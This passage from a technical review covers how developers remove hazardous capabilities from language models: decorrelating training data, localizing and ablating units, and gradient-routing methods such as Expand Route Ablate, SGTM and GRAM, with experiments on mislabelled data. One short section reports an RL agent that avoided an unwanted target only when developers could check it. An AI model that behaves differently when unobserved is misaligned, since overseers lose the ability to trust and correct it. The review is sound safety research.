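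Large weights can also lead the model to memorise documents. With the cells weighted to equal size, five passes through the corpus would show the model each plain hazardous document 125 times, close to the 128 repetitions that Ghosal and colleagues used to make models memorise stories. Memorising ten documents may teach the model little about hazardous writing in plain language generally. A few labelling errors in a cell of ten documents would also change its weight a great deal.

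### Filling cells before balancing them

All four cells contained documents before any reweighting, so under the corner condition that Dorrell and colleagues proved, the optimal network would already keep hazard and vocabulary in separate units. The developer therefore has little theoretical reason to reweight and accept an effective sample size of 131, or even 619.

If the corpus had no plain hazardous documents at all, reweighting could not help, because no weight can increase the contribution of an empty cell. Adding a handful of new documents would fill that cell. On this theory, a developer with limited effort should find and fill empty cells before adjusting the balance of the others.

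Balance may still matter. The rarest cell here holds 1 percent of the documents. When Dorrell and colleagues relaxed the penalty on reconstruction errors, a network still mixed its variables even though the data included a corner that rare. A moderate reweighting, such as the one that keeps the overall shares, would raise the cell to 8 percent.

The theorem also assumes that the network has more neurons than source variables. Researchers who study the internals of language models generally think that these models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, in which activity from one feature disturbs the reading of another. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that appear in passages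 of internet text. When features were correlated, the networks arranged them according to how often they were active together, so that the interference helped. This arrangement was more common in networks trained with weight decay, which is standard for language models. If hazard and specialist vocabulary usually occur together, overlapping them can therefore help a network that has too few dimensions to keep all its features separate, even when every combination occurs somewhere in the data.

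The quantity of data also matters under superposition. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with four dimensions on twelve kinds of sequence. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. Features that were scarce in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. Subsampling hazardous documents could therefore backfire, because it would lower the correlation between hazard and vocabulary but also make hazard rarer, and a rarer feature may end up sharing its direction with something else.

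Rebalancing can also affect abilities that the developer didn't mean to change. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) describes how an 11.5-million-parameter model gained and lost rules while training on a small synthetic corpus in which the researchers edited the statistics of gendered pronouns. It reports that filtering a corpus can remove a rare rule even if every example of it is kept, and that the loss curve doesn't reveal the change. Nobody has shown this at the scale of a commercial model, but a developer who reweights a corpus should test individual abilities rather than rely on the average loss.

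### When one ability builds on another

Some variables are correlated by coincidence. Hazardous protocols tend to use jargon because specialists write them, but a competent writer could express the same content plainly. Other variables are correlated because one skill needs the other. A protocol for growing a pathogen depends on facts about how cells grow, and rewording it doesn't remove those facts. If the table had a column for general biology instead of specialist vocabulary, nobody could write a document for the cell that has hazardous biology but no general biology.

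The counts don't distinguish the two cases, because the cell is empty in both. The practical test is to try to write the missing document. If every attempt either includes the general knowledge or is no longer hazardous, then the general knowledge is a prerequisite for the hazardous capability, and subsampling and reweighting can't remove the dependence either.

A capability can sometimes be deleted even if it has a prerequisite, because the prerequisite doesn't depend on the capability. In the earlier example where every hazardous passage was technical, a network could save energy by using one unit for hazardous passages and another for harmless technical ones. If we replace technicality with biology in that example, the network can still read harmless biology passages after the hazard unit is zeroed. It no longer recognises the biology in hazardous passages, but the developer may not mind.

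The deletion can't remove the simpler skills that help a network learn the capability. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task that shows how much such skills can help. In each of four simple subtasks, a network had to report whether four particular bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. In a composite task, it had to do the same for all sixteen bits together. When the training data included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, but none of 40 did when the data contained only the composite task. The successful networks probably solved the four small problems in one layer and combined the answers in the next.

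If hazardous skills are built in a similar way, a model that keeps general biology has most of what it needs to relearn them. This is an inference, since Michaud and colleagues measured how networks learn the composite task from scratch, not how they relearn it after deletion. They also call the task fairly contrived and point out that many narrow skills don't need broad training. The same limit applies to filtering and gradient routing, because any method that preserves the prerequisite makes the skill easier to relearn.

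### Finding the units after training

Even where decorrelation works, the developer still has to find the right units in the trained network, a step known as localization.

The models that Lo and colleagues pruned soon relearned place names. As a control, the researchers also zeroed a random half of the neurons in DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters. This lowered its F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than they got from zeroing the half that responded most to place names. After eight passes through the training data, the score was 0.453. Recovery after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the researchers deleted the wrong neurons, because a network can recover from losing almost any half of its neurons when the retraining data covers the whole task.

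Skills that share no inputs can still share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two composite tasks that depended on separate bits, then pruned as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover one task with a little more training. They could often recover some of the other task too. The amount varied with the random seed, and some networks lost the other task completely. No example involved both tasks, so the experiment did not test decorrelated data, and the training had no penalty to encourage compact groups of neurons. When they added such a penalty and trained further on only the task they were keeping, they could prune more neurons, and the other task did not return. A developer might need a penalty like this as well as a change to the corpus.

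Researchers disagree about how much the location matters. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning of questions and answers about invented authors in two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Three localization methods each picked the 10 percent of value vectors that seemed most relevant to the data to be forgotten. Value vectors are the rows of weights through which a layer adds information to the model's running representation. Updating these vectors gave a worse balance of forgetting and retention than updating a random 10 percent. On the Llama model, the random choice scored 0.529 and the three methods scored 0.491, 0.522 and 0.525, where higher is better.

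The methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues tested unlearning with perfect localization. They trained a model on the retain data, then taught it the forget data by changing only a random 10 percent of its value vectors. They then tried to remove that knowledge by updating either those vectors or a different 10 percent. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two scores, updating the correct vectors gave no significant advantage, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. They also adjusted each layer so that its outputs matched those of the model that had never seen the forget data. Updating the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the right ones.

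The *LACUNA* experiments suggest the opposite. Boglioni and colleagues scored how well each unlearning method concentrated its changes on the weights that held the planted personal details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, and the method given the correct location scored 0.915. They then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted each model 200 times per person for the deleted details. The method given the correct location resulted in the fewest leaked email addresses, but on numerical details it only tied with SimNPO, an existing method that trains the model against the data to be forgotten and had changed the wrong weights.

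The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Lee and colleagues ran the same algorithm in the right and wrong locations and scored how much the model forgot and retained during unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues compared an algorithm that knew the location with different algorithms that didn't, and tested whether the details came back after fine-tuning. Location may mainly affect how long a removal lasts. A clean test of this would run one algorithm in both locations and then attack both models. Both studies also planted the knowledge in chosen weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to a model that learned with all its parameters free to change, which is the kind decorrelation produces.

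Work on ordinarily trained models is more encouraging, at least for individual facts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters so that they gave the wrong sport for selected athletes. They located the facts either by causal tracing, which looks for components that strongly affect the final answer, or by a manual analysis, which looked for the layers where the athlete's sport first becomes readable from the model's internal activity. After editing, they retrained each model on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63 percent of the lost knowledge came back when the edits were based on causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent when they targeted the layers from the manual analysis.

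Causal tracing seems to find the components that turn a fact into an answer but miss where the model looks the fact up. The relearning comparison, however, relies on one task, because on the others the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all, whatever the method. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports the idea that some knowledge is compact enough to delete. It identifies parameter vectors for hundreds of concrete concepts in two open models and reports that directly ablating these vectors removes the associated knowledge, while existing unlearning methods barely change the vectors.

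A hazardous capability is broader than an athlete's sport or a single concept. *SCALPEL* (2026) tries to remove skills through small, targeted edits to the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, tested on 24 language tasks. Most removals moderately raised the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its loss, so lower is better. But removing the skill labelled "language generation" raised perplexity from 11 to 51, while accuracy on that task fell from 100 to 77.8 percent. This is an extreme case, since almost everything a language model does involves generating language. It suggests that the side effects of removal depend on how many other abilities are entangled with the target skill.

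### Whether less entanglement makes removal easier

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, provided early evidence that entanglement makes removal harder. They worked with image classifiers, using the network's internal representation of each image, or embedding. Their entanglement score is

(spread of the retain embeddings + spread of the forget embeddings) ÷ (separation of the two groups).

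Spread is the average squared distance of a group's embeddings from the group's mean. Separation is the average squared distance of the two group means from the overall mean. A high score means the two groups are diffuse and have nearly the same centre.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the training images by their distance from the overall mean and took blocks of 3,000 from different parts of the ranking as forget sets. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the sets' entanglement scores averaged about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They judged each unlearned model by how closely its accuracy on forget, retain and test images matched that of a model retrained without the forget set. Every unlearning method did worse on highly entangled sets than on less entangled ones. Performance dropped most for methods that teach the model wrong labels for forget images, probably because the model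 then also mislabels similar retain images.

The experiment varied which images the model had to forget but not the training data, so it can't show that editing a corpus reduces entanglement or makes a capability easier to delete. The forget sets may also have differed in other ways, since images near the average probably differ from unusual ones in more than their overlap with the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues have since trained language models to graded levels of entanglement, but they used gradient routing rather than changing the data.

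No published language-model study appears to decorrelate its training data and then ablate the units that hold the capability. The closest is an experiment by Li and colleagues, which changed a language model's training data and then measured how easily an unwanted behaviour could be controlled. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on a fixed quantity of clean web text plus 4chan posts, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. They then fitted simple classifiers to the activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Adding the 4chan posts made these classifiers slightly but reliably better at detecting toxic text, and more heads specialised in toxicity.

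Models trained on more toxic text also produced more of it by default. But when Li and colleagues shifted the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction during generation, the models trained on toxic data became less toxic than the one trained on none, up to a point. They also kept more of their general ability than models treated with other methods. This fits the idea that a capability with its own clear representation is easier to control. However, this steering leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without it gets the toxic behaviour back.

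The experiment also changed the amount of toxic text without separating toxicity from other features of the text. All the added text came from one forum, so toxicity was correlated with that forum's slang, topics and style. A decorrelated version would need toxic text in many other styles and harmless text in the forum's style.

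## How gradient routing assigns data to parameters

Cloud and colleagues define gradient routing as a general modification of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. With this method, a developer doesn't have to search the trained network for the units that hold the unwanted capability. Later versions differ mainly in where they mask gradients and how they treat retain data and unlabelled data.

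### Weights on the backward pass

Training on an example takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes a prediction and its loss. The backward pass starts from the loss and works back towards the input, computing how the loss depends on each unit's output. If a unit v feeds into several later units, its effect on the loss is the sum of its effects through each of them. Gradient routing multiplies each term of that sum by a weight α:

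routed ∂L/∂v = Σ α(v,u) × routed ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v.

Here L is the loss on one example, and the sum covers every unit u that receives v's output. The developer sets the weights, which can differ between examples. A weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along a connection, and a weight between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative weight reverses the gradient, so the parameters upstream of the connection move in the direction that increases the loss.

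These weights have no effect on the forward pass. Cloud and colleagues implement them with a stop-gradient operation, which passes a value forward but lets no gradient back. If a layer's output is a and the mask is m, the code replaces a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a).

The two terms always add up to a, so the later layers receive the same input as before. Only the first term carries a gradient, which is m times its usual size. Every example could have its own weight on every connection, but that would take a great deal of memory, so in practice all forget examples share one or a few masks, which cover only some of the layers.

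Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the designated parameters can build on what the rest of the network already does. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each domain of text its own expert subnetwork and runs only that expert on the domain's text, so an expert for a small domain has to learn basic language from very little data. When Roland and colleagues trained a DEMix model on synthetic stories, it reached a compute ratio of 0.25 on the general data, compared with 0.94 for their own routed model.

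### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned this rule into a removal procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter language model, using the children's stories about trees and forests. Each layer of the model contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP's up-projection weights feed a large set of hidden neurons, and its down-projection weights add the neurons' output to the model's running representation of the text.

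In the Expand step, they added 64 randomly initialised neurons to each MLP in the first five of the model's eight layers. They chose MLP neurons partly because earlier research suggests that language models store facts there, and partly because routing to attention heads hurt performance on the retain data more after ablation.

The Route step trained the whole model from scratch on all the stories. Retain stories updated all the parameters as usual. In forget stories, the mask on the original neurons of those five layers depended on how much more often a token occurs in forget stories than in retain stories. "Tree", which occurs only in forget stories, received a weight of −0.75, so the original neurons were trained to predict it worse while the added neurons learned to predict it. "Bird" is about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, which gives it a weight of about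 0.27. Common words such as "the" kept a weight of 1 or close to it.

The Ablate step deletes the added neurons. This also removes some general ability, because retain stories had been updating those neurons throughout training. Cloud and colleagues repaired the damage by fine-tuning on 64 retain stories, and they usually got the best result within two steps.

To check that the routing was responsible for the effect, a second model was expanded, ablated and fine-tuned without routing. Deleting that model's added neurons made almost no difference.

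Another concern with negative weights is that the original neurons might push the probability of "tree" down while the added neurons push it up, in which case deleting the added neurons might only suppress a few words. Preliminary measurements suggest that deletion does more than this. On the unrouted tokens in forget stories, the ablated models did worse on average than models trained only on retain stories. They did better on the routed tokens, where simple suppression would have made them do worse. Cloud and colleagues still regard the learning dynamics of gradient routing as an open question.

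### Masking activations or masking parameters

Expand, Route, Ablate masks the gradient at the neurons' outputs (activations). Shilov and colleagues instead mask the gradients of the parameters. This choice affects how much forget data leaks into the rest of the network and how well the designated parameters learn.

A network with five weights shows the difference. Weight w is in the designated part of an early layer and multiplies the input, which is 1. Weight a carries the result to a hidden unit designated for forget data, and weight b carries it to a general hidden unit. Weights c and d connect those two units to the prediction. All five weights equal 1, so the prediction is 2. The table gives each weight's gradient for a forget example whose correct answer is 3, where the loss is half the squared error.

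| Weight | Ordinary training | Activation mask on the general unit | Parameter mask on b and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, designated, early layer | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| a, into the designated unit | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| b, into the general unit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, out of the designated unit | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| d, out of the general unit | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Both masks stop the forget example from changing b, but the activation mask still lets it change d. That mask blocks only the gradient that flows back through the general unit's output, and d comes after that output. In a language model, d corresponds to the down-projection weights of the general neurons, so forget data can still update these weights, which remain after ablation.

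The activation mask also halves the gradient for w, because w affects the prediction through both hidden units and the mask blocks the gradient through one of them. This disturbs learning in every parameter whose gradient passes through a masked activation, including those that are supposed to learn from the example. Parameter masking avoids this by computing all the gradients normally and then setting those of b and d to zero before the update.

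Shilov and colleagues compared several versions of routing for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Cloud and colleagues' version ended training with about the same losses as a model trained without biology articles had a fifth of the way through. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask type, because Cloud and colleagues' version also leaves some layers unmasked. A more controlled test used the parameter-masking method but unmasked only the output projections of the MLPs and attention heads for forget data. Retain loss improved, but the trade-off between retaining and forgetting became worse than with full masking or data filtering, so the leak through weights like d matters in practice.

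They also tried switching off the general parameters in the forward pass on forget examples, so that the designated part had to make the prediction alone. This gave roughly the same balance as filtering out the biology articles, but used more compute.

### Three kinds of data in selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), designates some parameters in every layer of the model. In the Wikipedia experiment, these belonged to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. A designated neuron's parameters include both its incoming and outgoing weights. All other parameters are general, normally including the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

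The method sorts the training data into labelled forget data, labelled retain data and unlabelled data. The labels come from a classifier's confident decisions, and anything uncertain can be left unlabelled.

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network active | Gradients of general parameters set to zero | Designated only |
| Labelled retain | Designated parameters set to zero | Ordinary | General only |
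| Unlabelled | Whole network active | Ordinary | All |

The method for labelled retain data goes beyond gradient routing in the strict sense, because it changes the forward pass by setting the weights of neurons in the designated part to zero. Each neuron's output is then zero, so its outgoing weights receive no gradient. Its incoming weights receive none either, because the outgoing weights are zero. Training on retain examples therefore can't store anything there.

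More importantly, the general parameters learn to produce correct outputs without the designated ones. In the five-weight network, suppose the correct answer for a retain example is 2. With both hidden units active, the prediction is correct, so training leaves the weights unchanged. But half of the prediction comes from the designated unit, so after ablation the network would predict 1. If the designated unit is switched off for this example during training, the prediction starts at 1, and the general weights grow until they produce 2 on their own. Ablation then puts the model in a state it has already been trained in, whereas Expand, Route, Ablate has to repair the model afterwards.

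The method needs confident retain labels for only part of the harmless data. On Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues labelled 10 percent of the non-biology articles as retain data and left the rest unlabelled. In a second experiment, they trained a model on English and Spanish children's stories to remove its ability in Spanish, and labelled 25 percent of the English text as retain data. The boundary between general and designated parameters can also be adjusted. In the second experiment, they let both languages update the embeddings because Spanish uses many tokens that never occur in English.

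Unlabelled data trains the whole network as usual, which keeps its parts working together. A hazardous document without a label can therefore update any parameter. The method depends on such documents mostly updating the designated part anyway, and Shilov and colleagues report evidence that they do.

### One module for each domain

SGTM gives the developer one part to delete, while gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), published by Roland and colleagues in July 2026, provides one for each domain. The method appears in a conference listing as gradient-routed mixture-of-experts, but it has no learned router, which mixture-of-experts models normally use to choose experts. The domain label determines which module runs during training, and the developer chooses which modules to run afterward. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated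 on it, has not applied it to production models.

Each layer has a large general MLP, which is always active, and a small extra MLP for each domain. The output is

h_out = E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …,

where h is the layer's input, E₀ is the general MLP, and each m is 1 if that domain's module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment on dual-use text, the domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module had a tenth as many hidden neurons as the general MLP.

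On a batch of virology text, the general MLP and the virology module both run. The batch always updates the virology module. It updates the general parameters, including the general MLP, attention heads and embeddings, only with a set probability, and otherwise they stay frozen. Roland and colleagues set this probability to 0.3 for synthetic stories and 0.5 for dual-use text, whereas SGTM freezes the general parameters on every labelled forget example.

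They varied this probability from 0 to 1 on the stories. The scores in the table are compute ratios, so a developer wants them high in the first two rows and low in the others.

| Test data | General parameters always frozen on domain data | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Retained domains | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Removed domains | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removed domains, after fine-tuning on them | 0.78 | 0.97 |

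Letting domain data update the general parameters improves everything the developer wants to keep, because the model also learns general language skills from that data. But it also puts more of each domain's knowledge in the general parameters, where ablation can't remove it. With no freezing, deleting a module still lowered the score on its domain to 0.89, probably because each module learns from all of its domain's data. Fine-tuning then reversed nearly all of that drop.

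On each batch of general data, one randomly chosen module is switched on with a fixed probability and learns from the batch too. If that probability is zero, the modules never run on general text during training. In the story experiments, general performance was then 0.98 with all the modules deleted but only 0.87 with one switched on, because the module's output interfered with text it had never been trained on. When a module was always on during training, general performance with all of them deleted fell to 0.79, because the general parameters had come to depend on having a module present. For probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. Roland and colleagues used a probability of 0.5 for the stories and 0.2 for the dual-use text.

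When a batch has no label, every module runs and every parameter learns from it. To make this work well, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10 percent to 1.25 percent of an ordinary MLP's width, and the general MLP to 95 percent. They don't yet know how the method interacts with later stages of training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

Large training runs usually add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. If those batches have different routes, the sum mixes gradients that the routing was meant to keep apart, and they can't be separated afterwards. Roland and colleagues solve this by freezing modules separately for each small batch. In a single run with 200 million parameters, this raised the compute ratio on retained domains to 1.11, from 0.75 when all the small batches in an update shared a route. The ratio on removed domains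 barely changed. Most of their runs used a shared route for each update and compensated by drawing domain batches three or four times as often.

The update rule seems to matter more than the form of the modules. Roland and colleagues got similar results when they kept the training procedure the same but replaced the extra MLPs with low-rank adapters, which add a compact correction to existing weights.

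### Separating handwritten digits

Gradient routing controls which examples can update a set of parameters, but those parameters can still respond to other examples. Cloud and colleagues found this problem in a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

In one experiment, an autoencoder compressed each image of a digit into 32 numbers. During training, masks on this encoding let gradients from the reconstruction error pass only through the top 16 numbers for digits 0 to 4, and only through the bottom 16 for digits 5 to 9. The decoder always received all 32 numbers. The masking was meant to make each half of the encoding represent only its own digits.

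A good reconstruction from the full encoding can't show whether the routing worked, so two more networks, called certificate decoders, each learned to reconstruct every digit from one half of the encoding. Their training didn't affect the encoder. If the main decoder can reconstruct a 3 but a certificate decoder trained on the bottom half can't, then the bottom half probably holds little usable information about 3s. Like a relearning test, this gives a new network the chance to recover the information.

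The table shows the certificate decoder's average error per pixel when it works from the bottom half. If the split is successful, the error is high for digits 0 to 4 and low for digits 5 to 9.

| Training | Error, digits 0–4 | Error, digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with L1 and correlation penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing with L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
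| Routing without penalties, one main decoder per digit group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The L1 penalty raises the loss as activations in the encoding grow. The correlation penalty, which discourages the two halves of the encoding from varying together, helped but wasn't necessary. Without any penalties, routing failed to separate the digits. The bottom half became useless for both groups of digits when they shared a main decoder, and useful for both when each group had its own.

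Features learned from some digits also describe others. When Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder only on digits 5 to 9, with no penalty, its encoding was just as good for digits 0 to 4. Preventing digits 0 to 4 from updating the bottom half of the encoding therefore doesn't keep information about them out of it. The L1 penalty can, because routing masks only the reconstruction gradient. On an image of a 3, that gradient doesn't reach the bottom half, but the penalty still pushes the bottom half's activity towards zero.

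In the digit experiment, neither the penalties alone nor routing alone assigned the two groups to different halves. The modularity theory of Dorrell and colleagues also relies on an activity penalty. The parallel is only partial, because the theory penalizes squared activity and forbids negative activity, whereas the digit experiment penalizes absolute activity and lets the encoder produce negative numbers. But in both cases, a unit that could respond to something stays silent only if responding is penalized.

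Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say that it requires a specific setup and heavy regularisation. With other settings, the two groups still differed in average error, but the reconstructions looked less clearly different. They also used routing to split the internal representation of an image classifier with 100 categories. Quick tests suggested that routing caused most of that separation and the L1 penalty only strengthened it, but routing also lowered the classifier's accuracy. In the story experiment with Expand, Route, Ablate, the L1 penalty was too weak to have a detectable effect on the loss. Such a penalty is therefore not always necessary, but a developer may need one when the forget and retain data share many low-level features.

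### What the designer still has to choose

With gradient routing, the developer chooses before training begins which parameters are meant to hold the capability, and so already knows which ones to delete after training to remove it. Changing the training data can't determine that location in advance.

Gradient routing can target a very small part of a model. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for the token "California" through a single dimension of the residual stream, across 13 of the model's 20 layers. After training, adding a constant to that dimension made the model write about California. But the dimension also became associated with Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which they had not routed, so choosing where labelled examples go doesn't fully determine what the chosen part will represent.

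The designer has to decide which data to route and at what level of detail. SGTM labelled whole Wikipedia articles by topic, and GRAM labelled text by the collection it came from. In a larger experiment on virology, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 individual tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "cell". Token labels are easy to produce, but they ignore context, so "cell" is routed the same way in a sentence about prisons as in one about cell cultures. Cloud and colleagues expect some problems to need routes that depend on the whole passage.

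The size and type of the designated part also matter. It needs enough capacity to learn what the developer sends to it, but there is no formula for how much. Methods also differ in which components they use. SGTM designates both attention heads and MLP neurons, although Cloud and colleagues had found routing to attention heads damaging. Those results came from different masks and models, so neither rules out the other choice.

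The strength of the mask varies just as widely. For labelled forget data, the weight on the general neurons went as low as −0.75 in the story experiment and was almost exactly zero in the virology experiment. It is zero in SGTM, and in GRAM it is randomly 0 or 1, with an average of 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments. A strict mask isolates the capability better but can also prevent the model from learning it well. With SGTM's default settings, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before ablation. Shilov and colleagues got a much more capable version by enlarging the designated part and letting biology articles update the embeddings and the MLPs' down-projection weights. Weak performance before ablation only matters to a developer who wants to offer the full model to vetted users as well as publish the ablated one.

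Cloud and colleagues compare these decisions to designing a network's architecture, which relies on intuition and trial and error. They report that results are sensitive to each of these decisions and recommend small preliminary experiments.

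## What happens when hazardous data is mislabelled or unlabelled

Gradient routing and reweighting both rely on hazard labels. In practice a classifier assigns these labels, and a pretraining corpus is too large for people to check them all. The classifier can pass a hazardous document as harmless (a false negative) or flag a harmless document as hazardous (a false positive). Lowering the score at which it flags a document reduces false negatives but adds false positives.

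A filter that catches most hazardous data can also remove a lot of harmless data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* (2025). It caught 98 percent of the hazardous material (its recall), but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous (its precision). Filtering with it removed more than 8 percent of the training data.

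With data filtering, hazardous documents that the filter misses stay in the corpus, and the model learns from them as it does from any other text. Gradient routing may offer some protection. Cloud and colleagues found that it still removed capabilities when some of the forget data was unlabelled. They proposed that unlabelled forget data tends to train the designated parameters even though no mask routes its gradients there, an effect they call absorption.

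### Why missed documents can train the designated part

A toy model shows how absorption could work. Suppose the network's prediction on a hazardous document is r + f, where r comes from the general parameters and f from the designated ones. The correct answer is 1, and r and f both start at 0. A share p of hazardous documents are labelled. The mask restricts training to f on those documents, while training updates r and f equally on the unlabelled ones.

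If the training steps are small, f grows on every document and r grows only on the missed ones, so r is always (1 − p) times f. Learning stops when the two add up to 1, which gives

r = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

Ablating the designated part sets f to zero but leaves r unchanged. r ends at one third of the target when half the hazardous documents are labelled, and at one eleventh when 90 percent are. A filtered model has no designated part, and the only hazardous documents it trains on are the ones the labelling missed. If it trains to convergence, r reaches 1, the full target, so the model has learned everything the developer wanted to keep out.

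The difference arises because r and f share one error. Labelled documents train f, which also reduces the error on missed documents, so those documents cause smaller updates to r. This helps only if training is long enough that the model would otherwise have learned something from the missed documents. The table shows how much of the target the general parameters learn when 90 percent of the hazardous documents have labels. The amount of training is the number of hazardous documents, including those the filter removes, times the step size.

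| Amount of training | Filtered model | Routed model after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 9% |
| 50 | 99% | 9% |

The toy model leaves out several things, which would not all change the result in the same direction. It assumes that both parts learn at the same speed, although the designated part of a real model is usually much smaller. With 90 percent labelled, r would end at one half instead of one eleventh if it learned ten times as fast as f on missed documents.

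It also leaves out how a network builds on features it already has. Suppose r and f are each the product of two weights, as when a neuron's incoming weight is multiplied by its outgoing weight. All four weights start at 0.1. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the other weight in its product, so whichever of r and f is larger grows faster. With half the documents labelled, r now ends at about 0.10 instead of 0.33. With 90 percent labelled, it ends at about 0.016 instead of 0.09.

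This is closer to the explanation that Cloud and colleagues propose, in which labelled data creates features in the designated part of the network that also help predict related unlabelled text. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. However, the toy setup has no retain data, and it assumes that missed documents look just like labelled ones, which may be badly wrong for real classifiers.

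### Stories with some of the labels missing

Cloud and colleagues tested this with their stories about trees and forests, which made up 20 percent of the training data. They varied the share of these stories that had labels and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. They kept the labels on the test stories correct and ran each setting at least five times. They measured removal by comparing forget loss before and after each method, and again after retraining the model on 64 forget stories.

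Expand, Route, Ablate raised forget loss more than data filtering did whenever any labels were missing, both before and after retraining. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining, as expected. Routing also made the model worse at retain stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. The experiment didn't compare the methods at equal retain loss, so it doesn't show which one removes more for the same damage.

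Separate modules alone did not produce the effect. DEMix, which gives each domain its own expert, failed whenever less than 100 percent of the forget stories were labelled. Deleting its forget expert made the model better at forget stories. That expert had learned only from the labelled forget stories, while the retain expert had learned from the much larger set of retain stories and all the unlabelled forget stories.

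This is because DEMix runs only the general expert on an unlabelled hazardous document, so in the toy model the prediction is r alone. What f has learned can't reduce the error, and r keeps growing until it reaches 1. Absorption needs the designated part to be active when the model processes a missed document.

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) has the same problem if the classifier confidently labels a hazardous document as retain data. SGTM switches off the designated parameters on data with that label, so the document would train only the general parameters. A hazardous document with no label is much less of a problem, because the whole network is active when the model trains on it. A developer using SGTM should therefore give retain labels only to documents that are very unlikely to be hazardous, and leave doubtful ones unlabelled.

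Cloud and colleagues also tried routing with very few labels in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. An agent moved around a small grid containing two kinds of target and was supposed to reach one kind and avoid the other. The reward could depend on the kind of target reached only in labelled episodes, which were chosen at random. Labelled episodes updated a separate module for each kind of target, and unlabelled episodes updated the whole network. With 5 percent of episodes labelled, using only the module for the wanted target worked about as well as the competing methods did with six times as many labels.

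The agent could see which targets the developers could check. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the unwanted target when developers could check it and to seek it out otherwise. Gradient routing avoided this behaviour, although Cloud and colleagues stress that the setting is very simple.

### How much leaks into the general parameters

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more closely in their bilingual experiment. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English children's stories and Spanish translations of them, with the aim of removing the Spanish. The corpus had 466 million English tokens and 718 million Spanish tokens. The designated part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. To imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish stories, they moved a random share of those stories into the unlabelled data.

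When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish, the filtered model's forget loss dropped quickly. SGTM's forget loss dropped much more slowly and ended higher than the filtered model's at every nonzero error rate tested. SGTM also had a higher retain loss. With 1 percent of the Spanish missed, its final retain loss was the same as the filtered model's about 80 percent of the way through training. But at equal retain loss, SGTM had the higher forget loss and came close to a model trained with a perfect filter.

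To express the result in tokens, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve from which they could read how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach any given forget loss. They define leakage as

(Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match the ablated model's forget loss) ÷ (Spanish tokens the labeller missed).

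Leakage is 1 for data filtering by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. When the labels missed 20 percent of the Spanish, SGTM's training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but the ablated model performed like an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage was therefore about 0.007. A filter would have had to catch about 99.87 percent of the Spanish to match that performance.

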